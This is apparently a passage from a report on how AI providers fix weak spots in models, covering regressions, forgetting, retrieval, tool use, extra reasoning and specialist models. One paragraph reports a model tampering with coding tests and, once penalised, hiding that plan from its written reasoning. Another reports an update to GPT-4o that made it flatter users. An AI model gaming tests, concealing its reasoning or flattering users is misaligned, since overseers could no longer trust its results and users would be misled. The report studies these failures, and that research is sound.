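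An average score can hide such losses. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the update may have fixed 2% of tasks and broken none, or fixed 5% and broken 3%. In the second case, people who relied on the model for the broken tasks are worse off even though the average rose. Researchers call these newly broken tasks *negative flips*. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained an updated model to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two of Meta's open models.

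A fix can do enough damage outside the target region to cancel its benefit, even when that damage is too small to notice. Suppose a region receives 1% of tasks and a fix halves its error rate from 40% to 20%, preventing two failures per 1,000 tasks overall. A rise of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate on all other tasks would cancel that benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.2%, a provider would have to grade about 190,000 answers from each version. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, but most test suites are much smaller than that.

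OpenAI missed a larger regression in April 2025, when it released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery specifically.

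The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep some of the old data in the new training. Béthune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that including just 1% pretraining text in the fine-tuning data was enough to prevent models from forgetting the pretraining data. This takes very little extra data, but it protects the model's predictions on general text, not necessarily the behaviour it learned in post-training.

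How much a model forgets when it learns a new task also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models the same new tasks by reinforcement learning and by imitation of examples, and the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less because it starts from answers the model already gives. A provider can therefore use this distance as an early warning of forgetting, before it has tested every other region.

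### Shortcuts that come back

Some fixes fail because they make the model rely more on a different misleading cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained image models to tell city cars from country cars, using pictures in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. Methods meant to stop a model from relying on the background made it rely more on the object. A provider that tested only for reliance on the background would have concluded that the fix had worked.

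The same thing happens with graded tasks. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a model that passed coding tests by tampering with them, often after stating its plan in its written reasoning. When they penalised such plans during training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Repairing the grader is safer than punishing the signs of cheating, but each repair fixes only the shortcuts someone has found. A provider can also build a second grader that works differently and keep it out of training. If the training reward keeps rising while scores from the second grader stay flat, the model has probably found another shortcut.

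### Whether a fix covers the whole region

A provider normally tests a fix on cases similar to those it used for training, so the result may not hold for the rest of the region. Suppose a training environment resembles 60% of a region's tasks. Training lowers the error rate on those tasks from 40% to 10% but leaves it at 40% on the others. The error rate would be 10% on a test drawn from the environment, but users would see 22% across the whole region.

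Bhatia's puzzle solver failed on a board one move from completion and also on a board that was already solved. Only two boards are one move from completion, because the empty square ends in a corner and only two tiles can slide into it. If a developer added those two boards to the training data, the model could get a perfect score on boards one move from completion but might still fail on boards two or three moves away.

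The provider should therefore test on variations it left out of training, such as a different file format, customer or length of task. This only partly solves the problem in jobs that involve dealing with other people, because a model that has learned to negotiate with simulated clients may have learned mostly how the simulation behaves.

Waymo, the US robotaxi company, has had to fix a weak region publicly. Drivers in the US generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. According to a letter from NHTSA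 to Waymo, the district reported that at least five of these happened after Waymo had updated its software to address the problem.

In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received newer software. Further violations followed in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry. Its preliminary report says that in one case that month, a Waymo car queried a remote worker about whether a bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Better recognition of buses would have prevented this only if it had also raised the car's confidence enough that it didn't query the worker.

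The Austin cases show that the early updates did not cover the whole weak region. They don't show how much the updates helped, because the district counted only violations, not the times Waymo's cars stopped correctly for a bus. To be 95% confident that its cars fail at fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. It could stage most of them on a closed course, but the staged buses would behave as Waymo's engineers expect.

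## Retrieval, tools and extra computation at the time of use

All the fixes described so far change the model itself. A provider can also leave the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) unchanged and have the system look up documents, run a program or compute for longer before it answers. These remedies add to the cost of every request that uses them, whereas the cost of training is the same however many people later use the model.

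### How retrieval works

Retrieval starts with *indexing*, which the provider does once for each document. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) split web pages into overlapping passages of 900 tokens. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to turn each passage into an embedding, and stored the embeddings in an index that makes similar ones quick to find. When a question arrives, the system embeds it and searches for the passages with the most similar embeddings. In this study, it put the top five passages before the question and gave the combined text to the language model to answer.

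Many systems add *reranking*, in which another model compares the question with each of the top passages and reorders them by relevance. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, reranked the top 100 passages. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 1.5% without retrieval, 65.7% with retrieval, and 74.0% with both retrieval and reranking.

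An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and needs no training. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares search methods on the same 500 questions as a collection grows to 511,959 company documents. BM25 took the lead at about 10 million tokens and kept it at every larger size tested, ahead of embedding search. A provider that adds documents for a weak region should therefore test its search at full size, because the best method for a small collection may not be the best for a large one.

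### Rare facts and larger models

The case for retrieval rests partly on two studies of older models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

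People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

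Neither more data nor a larger model looked like a practical remedy. Different training datasets covered much the same facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their counts of relevant documents. By extrapolation, BLOOM would have needed over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵, so the estimate is rough. Giving the model three paragraphs found by BM25 improved accuracy at every level of rarity, and most on rare facts.

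Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found the same pattern using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and retrieval beat GPT-3 on these questions.

Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of all questions but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the newly wrong ones, so the new errors came mostly from failed searches.

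Part of this history no longer applies to newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the missing name or date and had it fill in that detail. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of them. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

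Larger models have therefore become much better at storing rare facts than the 2022 trends suggested. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers probably prioritise it in training. A model can't recall facts it has never read, such as a company's internal price list, so the provider still needs retrieval or new training data for those.

### Pretraining data or a searchable store

If models store facts that they fail to recall, retrieval should help even when it searches text the model has already trained on. Fang and colleagues found that it does. They pretrained models of five sizes, let them search the same datasets, and calculated how much more pretraining compute each model would have needed to do as well on MMLU without retrieval:

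| Pretraining compute (operations) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions hardly changed the result. Retrieval improved results as much as using 6.2 times the compute on average in science and mathematics, but only 2.5 times in the humanities, so it may do more than supply missing facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that reading extra text may also give the model more opportunity to process the question.

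Singh and colleagues measured an exchange rate between the two uses of data. For a model pretrained on D tokens with a store of R tokens, they calculated D*, the amount of pretraining that would give the same result without the store. The exchange rate is

(D* − D)/R,

the number of pretraining tokens that each stored token replaces. It passed 1 at about five pretraining tokens per parameter. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, a stored token replaced 0.23 pretraining tokens at one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. The rate rises largely because further pretraining achieves less by then. It doesn't mean that retrieval itself improves the model more.

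Saving training tokens does not necessarily save compute. Embedding one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, about the same as training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.7 tokens. At that rate, the retrieval store saves no compute upfront, and it adds compute to every question. For a larger language model, the comparison favours the store, because pretraining on each token takes more compute while embedding it takes the same amount.

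Which models gain most depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues' models had at most 3 billion parameters. The smaller ones gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, but the larger ones gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that mid-sized models gained more from a larger store than very small or very large ones did. The rise and fall in Fang and colleagues' last column fits this pattern. A very small model probably can't make good use of the retrieved text, while a very large one can more often answer without it.

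A relatively small retrieval store can provide most of the benefit. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. According to Ning and colleagues, larger stores help mainly because they contain passages that answer more questions. A provider whose model is weak in a specific area should therefore focus on adding the documents missing from that area, even if they barely increase the store's size.

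### What tools fix and what they break

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a multiplication or a few lines of code. An ordinary program carries it out, and the system adds the result to the text the model is working from. A calculator multiplies long numbers as reliably as short ones, so it removes arithmetic errors from any calculation the model sets up correctly. A database can similarly prevent errors about facts that change daily, such as stock levels, which change too often for any training run to keep up.

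The errors that remain come from how the model uses the tool. In an invented example, a model working alone gets 30% of long sums wrong. Given a calculator, the model uses it for 95% of the sums, enters the right sum in 97% of those calls, and uses the result properly for 98% of the correctly entered sums. Its error rate falls to about 6%, and a better calculator would not lower it further. If the model behaved the same way on short sums, which it gets wrong only 2% of the time alone, the calculator would raise its error rate to nearly 5%.

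Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a code interpreter (a tool that runs programs the model writes). They chose problems where code would help but not be enough. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 percentage points, GPT-5 gained 4.4, and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3.

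With the interpreter, models also made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more mistakes of logic and more unjustified assumptions. In one example, a model searched numerically for a minimum instead of deriving it. It got the right answer but did not show that no smaller value existed. The effect was moderate on average, and its measurement relies on an AI judge's assessment of the solutions. The tool is a clear improvement on most of these models for a customer who needs only the number, but somebody who needs a proof might be better off without it.

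Models also call tools when they shouldn't. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate reached 37.5% among open models. Models can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that, for every pairing of model and problem set, at least 15% of the errors came from the model keeping to its own wrong reasoning after a tool had given it a correct result.

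Better reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) finds that after reinforcement learning on mathematics without tools, models became more prone to tool hallucination, which means calling the wrong tool or misusing one. A provider that relies on a tool to cover a weak region should therefore retest the model's use of that tool after each round of post-training, even when the training was aimed at something else.

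### Extra computation as a second opinion

Gans treats extra reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate of the answer. The system's ordinary estimate has an expected squared error of v. Reasoning adds an independent estimate with an expected squared error of s, which he calls its noise. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its error. The inverses then add up, so the combined error is

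1/(1/v + 1/s) = vs/(v + s).

With s = 1, the results are:

| Error before reasoning (v) | Error after reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.01 |

Extra computation reduces large errors much more than small ones. Reasoning lowers a task's error by only 9% if it starts at 0.1 but by 91% if it starts at 10, so the ratio between the two errors falls from 100 to 10. However large the original error, the combined error stays below s.

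The cap also lowers the value of other fixes in the same region. Better training that reduced v from 10 to 2 would remove 8 units of error from a system that answers immediately, but only 0.24 from a system that reasons first, whose error would fall from 0.91 to 0.67.

Gans also works out when reasoning is worth paying for. Let it cost a share c of the value of a flawless answer, and let q be the user's tolerance for error, as before. A user who can see v should pay for reasoning instead of taking the quick answer when

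v²/(v + s) > cq.

If q is 2, c is 0.1 and s is 1, the user should pay for the reasoned answer whenever v is above about 0.56. If the reasoning is poorer and s is 3, they should pay only when v is between about 0.88 and 4.5. Above about 4.5, even the reasoned answer is too unreliable to be worth its cost, so the user should do without.

A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight understates how much reasoning helps users, because they spend more of their time in long gaps. On the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, reasoning with s = 1 lowers the average error by about 0.09 within a short span and 0.80 within a long one. The average reduction is 0.45 if the benchmark counts each span equally, but 0.66 for somebody walking across, who spends more time on the long spans.

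This account's weak point is its assumption that the second estimate is independent. A model that reasons from a false belief may repeat its mistake in more detail. Running the model many times and taking the most common answer removes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that all runs share. When Fang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and no retrieval, its score on competition mathematics rose from 48.7% to 55.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions rose only from 30.6% to 31.4%.

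Evidence on factual recall is closer to Gans's account. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and on questions that reversed the order in which the source presented the information. On Kelly and colleagues' picture questions, however, longer computation helped much less than on text, so s can be high in the region a provider wants to fix.

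Providers can also combine retrieval with extra computation. On MMLU, taking the most common of several answers raised Llama's score from 71.6% to 75.3%, retrieval with reranking raised it to 77.7%, and using both raised it to 81.0%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods seem to correct mostly different errors on this test.

### Paying upfront or per request

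Let an upfront fix cost F and a per-request remedy cost k each time, and let them work equally well. The total costs are equal after

F/k

requests in the affected region. With fewer requests than that, the per-request remedy is cheaper.

In the earlier ranking example, invoices in several currencies made up 0.1% of 100 million requests, and a fix cost $100,000. Suppose that a currency tool and some extra reasoning would reduce errors just as much, at 5 cents per request. Break-even is at 2 million invoice requests, and the provider expects only 100,000. The total then depends on how well the system recognises an invoice:

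| Remedy | Requests that incur the charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront fix | none | $100,000 |
| Per request, invoices only | 100,000 | $5,000 |
| Per request, invoices and 1% of everything else | about 1.1 million | $55,000 |
| Per request, everything | 100 million | $5,000,000 |

Per-request remedies suit rare regions because an upfront fix costs no less when few people need it. The provider still has to find the failures, build a dataset or grader and check for regressions. The total cost of a per-request remedy falls when fewer requests need it, so a provider that overestimates demand loses very little. If invoices had made up 2% of requests, the two approaches would have cost the same.

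This advantage disappears if the system can't identify which requests belong to the region. In the example, the per-request remedy becomes more expensive than the upfront fix once the system wrongly applies it to more than about 1.9% of other requests. If the system missed a fifth of the invoices, there would be 4,000 failures that the upfront fix would have prevented. At $10 each, they would add $40,000 of harm and cancel nearly all of the saving in the table's third row.

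Some weak regions are easy to recognise. A short program could spot the nearly solved boards that Bhatia's puzzle solver gets wrong and pass them to a search algorithm. Mallen and colleagues used a similarly simple rule for factual questions, retrieving only when the subject had few enough page views. Their best version, which combined retrieval with background passages written by GPT-3, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points above any method that treated all questions alike. Retrieving selectively could also halve the cost of using GPT-3. Few weak regions have a public measure as convenient as page views, so a provider will often have to train a classifier and accept its mistakes.

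Retrieval takes compute both up front and with each question. Singh and colleagues estimate that embedding a store of 20 billion tokens takes about a quarter of the compute used to pretrain their 3-billion-parameter model. Each question then takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, mostly to process the five retrieved passages. A million questions would add only 2% of the pretraining compute, but about 44 million would add as much as pretraining itself. A service that answered a million questions a day would reach that total in about six weeks, so its provider would have good reason to use retrieval only when a question needs it.

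## Whether targeted fixes keep their value as models grow

A targeted fix is worth the upfront effort only if people use it for long enough, and a better general model may arrive first and make it unnecessary. But a better model can also reduce the work needed for the next fix. When deciding whether to fix a weak spot now, a provider has to weigh these effects and consider how much of the work it could reuse on its next model.

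### Fewer examples for the same result

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured how the base model affects what fine-tuning achieves. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation, and fitted the formula

L = A/(X^α · D^β) + E.

Here L is the prediction error on test text, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the floor. X is either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, with a separate fit for each. Under this formula, doubling X lowers the error as much as multiplying the fine-tuning examples by 2^(α/β). The exponents that Zhang and colleagues found for tuning the whole model give these exchange rates:

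| Task | Doubling the model's size is worth | Doubling its pretraining data is worth |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 11 times the examples | 2.6 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Summarising news in four languages | 6.8 times | 2.4 times |

A fix for German that took 1.1 million sentence pairs with one model would take about 100,000 with a model twice the size. If examples are expensive, it can make sense to wait for the larger model.

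The same formula also implies that each fix achieves less on a larger model. Doubling the German examples removes about 10% of the reducible error at any size, but a model with 8 billion parameters has only about a third as much reducible error as one with 1 billion. Scale therefore lowers the return on each example, which makes the two kinds of spending substitutes in the sense used for Gans's model. They look like complements only to a provider that has to reach a fixed standard, because a larger model needs fewer examples to reach it.

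These exchange rates are rough. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of size from just four models, and their largest English–Chinese model did worse than the formula predicted.

### Better base models and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a better base model can raise the return on practice itself. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games and then had them practise puzzles that a program could grade exactly. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and described the share of puzzles solved on a single try by

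R = f(L) + g · log₁₀(C/C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Models with lower pretraining loss had higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest reference amount. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from the same extra practice, as shown by a steeper slope, g. By the fitted formula, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same relationships in mathematics.

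Pretraining had a weaker effect on the slope for easy puzzles, where the stronger models already had near-perfect scores. A provider can therefore expect more pretraining to increase the value of practice on tasks where the model is mediocre and to reduce it where the model is nearly perfect.

A larger model doesn't always gain more from reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, the larger model scored higher but had improved no more than the smaller one. When they instead gave the smaller model 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, its gain from reinforcement learning rose substantially.

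The extra tokens lengthened pretraining by only a fifth, so their content probably mattered more than their number. In this experiment, a targeted fix in post-training was best complemented by another in pretraining. By contrast, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger models consistently learned more from each example and each unit of compute, although this advantage levelled off as models grew.

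### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage with later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and taught each one to follow instructions. Before this tuning, versions with more pretraining always did better. After it, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version did about as well as one with half as much pretraining.

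Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and beyond some point in pretraining, the growing damage from those changes outweighs what the model gained from the extra pretraining.

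The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The experiments don't establish that this ratio determines when the effect appears, but if it does, the risk is greatest for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. The mathematics model that Shen and colleagues studied had at most 200 tokens per parameter, so its steady improvement doesn't contradict the overtraining result.

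In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) dispute the cause, blaming the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this leaves the model more sensitive to later changes. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the point in pretraining where the developers began to lower the rate.

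The learning rate may not fully explain why longer training runs produce more sensitive models. In their small-scale experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the effect of run length is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

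A provider can reduce the damage that overtraining does to fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still teaches the new task, because models tuned this way forgot less. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes not lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Overtraining is therefore more a reason to test how well a base model can be fine-tuned than to stop scaling up.

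### Specialists that general models overtook

The clearest evidence for substitution comes from companies that built a specialist model and soon saw a general one do better. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, March 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained for its own industry on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion of general text. Wu and colleagues argued that general models could not replace specialist ones, and their model outperformed the existing models they tested on financial tasks by a wide margin. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training Bloomberg's model at $2.67 million.

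By July, researchers could compare it with GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, also included small models that other researchers had trained for a single task:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about financial reports in a conversation | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
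| Judging sentiment in news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, with its largest lead in numerical reasoning. But the small models stayed well ahead of GPT-4 on the headline and name-finding tasks. An older statistical method trained on agreements similar to those in the test was best at finding names. Its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2 when it was trained on general text, so its advantage came from the training data.

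Bloomberg's broad, expensive specialist model lost its lead within months, while some narrow and much cheaper ones kept theirs. This suggests that a targeted fix lasts longer when it supplies something a general model wouldn't otherwise learn, such as the exact labels a customer wants. Bloomberg's model may still have been worth the money, because Li and colleagues could not test GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tasks.

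A similar case arose later that year in medicine, where Google had adapted its PaLM 2 model as Med-PaLM 2. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes how GPT-4, with no special training in medicine, outperformed Med-PaLM 2 using a combination of general prompting methods. GPT-4 achieved the best results to date on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model.

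### Specialists that still lead

General models and specialist tools are still competing in medicine, and both have improved. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a study published in June 2026 by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone. The study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real clinical questions, for which physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

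Both companies objected. OpenEvidence argued that general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, a problem the study's reviewers had also raised. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had sought access to its system for a competing product. Oermann and colleagues stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as the rules required.

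Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The table gives each system's wins minus losses on accuracy, as a share of its comparisons:

| System | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% |
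| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% |

OpenEvidence helped plan this study, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. The questions also came from its own users, which probably helped it, and its margin fell to 14.1% on questions from an independent benchmark. But a provider that targets a group of users should do best on their questions, so the advantage is partly what the company set out to build. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which may explain some of its deficit.

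Neither study is conclusive. The second has six times as many real questions as the first, but one of the competitors collected its data. Both studies also predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

Results for smaller medical models are mixed too. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma 3 model, averaged 78.5% in *PsychiatryBench*, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but was well behind the best ones at writing management plans. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), which used photographs of wounds, ChatGPT (72.5%) and Claude (62.1%) scored higher than the medical models. Neither version of MedGemma beat plain Gemma 3, so the medical training seems not to have helped on this task.

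This may be partly because specialist models are narrow even within medicine. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) finds that specialist models often lead on the type of image they trained on but do poorly on rare types.

A specialist model can be less accurate than a general one and still be worth using because it costs less to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest MedGemma needs 500 times less computation than the most computationally demanding model in the comparison, and that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. A hospital that reads millions of scans might reasonably choose MedGemma even if a general model were slightly more accurate.

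Specialised systems can, however, use more compute than general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents built around general models were modestly more accurate than the models alone, but used over ten times as many tokens in some settings.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that throughout the history of AI, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and general methods that could use more computation repeatedly overtook them. In chess, for example, large-scale search beat programs built on experts' understanding of the game. Sutton acknowledged that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, but argued that it eventually stops helping and that researchers are slow to accept this because they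 find building it in satisfying.

Later history has mostly supported him. An economist writing for Econlib in early 2026 gives three examples. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, language models replaced hand-written rules of grammar, and neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for detecting edges and shapes in images.

The economist has two main objections to Sutton's argument. The first is that energy and data are limited, so progress will also need better methods. The second is that people still have to shape what large models do, for instance by rating their answers. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that Sutton was calling for better general learning methods, so needing them doesn't refute him, and that AI may soon do much of the work of finding them.

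Buckner is right about the first objection. The second matters more for targeted fixes, because most of them don't build in knowledge in the way Sutton criticised, as a hand-written rule for reading invoices would. A general method can learn from a thousand graded invoices, and a larger model may learn more from them. Sutton's argument is therefore a good reason to spend on data and graders instead of rules, but it doesn't show that a provider should wait for scale. Even a fix that helps only in the short run may earn back its cost.

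### The working life of a fix

A fix is an asset that loses its value when a general model no longer needs it. If it yields a benefit of b a month and the next general model removes the problem after T months, the fix pays only if

bT > cost.

In the earlier ranking example, the fix for invoices in several currencies cost $100,000 and prevented $200,000 of harm over 100 million requests. If those requests arrive over ten months, the monthly benefit b is $20,000 and the fix breaks even after five months. The provider would lose $20,000 if a better model made the fix unnecessary after four months. If the fix takes two months to build, it breaks even only if the next model is at least seven months away when work starts.

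The provider rarely knows T. Suppose instead that there is a fixed chance each month that a new model removes the problem. The fix then lasts an average of 1 divided by that chance, in months. At 10% a month, it lasts ten months and returns $200,000. At 20%, it only breaks even, and above that the provider should wait or use a per-request remedy. For example, a currency tool at 5 cents per invoice would cost about $500 a month if the system could recognise the invoices, and the provider could switch it off as soon as a better model arrived.

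The calculation so far treats the whole $100,000 as lost when the model changes, but much of the work can carry over. The cost might divide like this:

| Part of the fix | Cost | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | $15,000 | Still usable |
| Training examples | $35,000 | Still usable |
| Grader | $20,000 | Still usable after a new check |
| Tuning and regression tests | $30,000 | The provider has to repeat them |

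Suppose a new base model arrives after four months and lasts another four. If it still has the whole problem, the provider can fix it again for $30,000 and gain another $80,000, turning the loss of $20,000 into a profit of $30,000. If the new model has only half the problem, a second fix gains $40,000, which is still worth doing, but the two fixes together lose $10,000. The provider recovers the cost of both fixes if the second gains at least five eighths as much as the first.

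Even the reusable parts of a fix lose value over time. The provider can use an old test set to check whether a new model still needs the fix, but the results become misleading if the questions and answers get into the training data. The old training examples may be too easy for a stronger model to learn from, and the model may find a shortcut that the old grader accepts. A retrieval store doesn't depend on the language model, and the provider can keep its embeddings as long as it keeps the same embedding model, but the facts in the store can go out of date.

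### Carrying tuned weights to a new model

Tuned weights are the part of a targeted fix most closely tied to the model it was made for. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from clinical text, attributes the weak results of many medical models partly to their outdated base models. Developers had added medical knowledge, but the base models' general weaknesses remained.

Many developers tune only a small set of weights added to the base model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) notes that performance drops significantly when these weights are moved directly to an updated base model. It proposes training them so that they depend less on details of the old model, and reports results up to 30% better than direct transfer, without retuning after the update.

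Another method works on weights that already exist. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts the old base model's weights from those of its tuned version and adds the difference to the new base model:

new tuned model = new base + (old tuned − old base).

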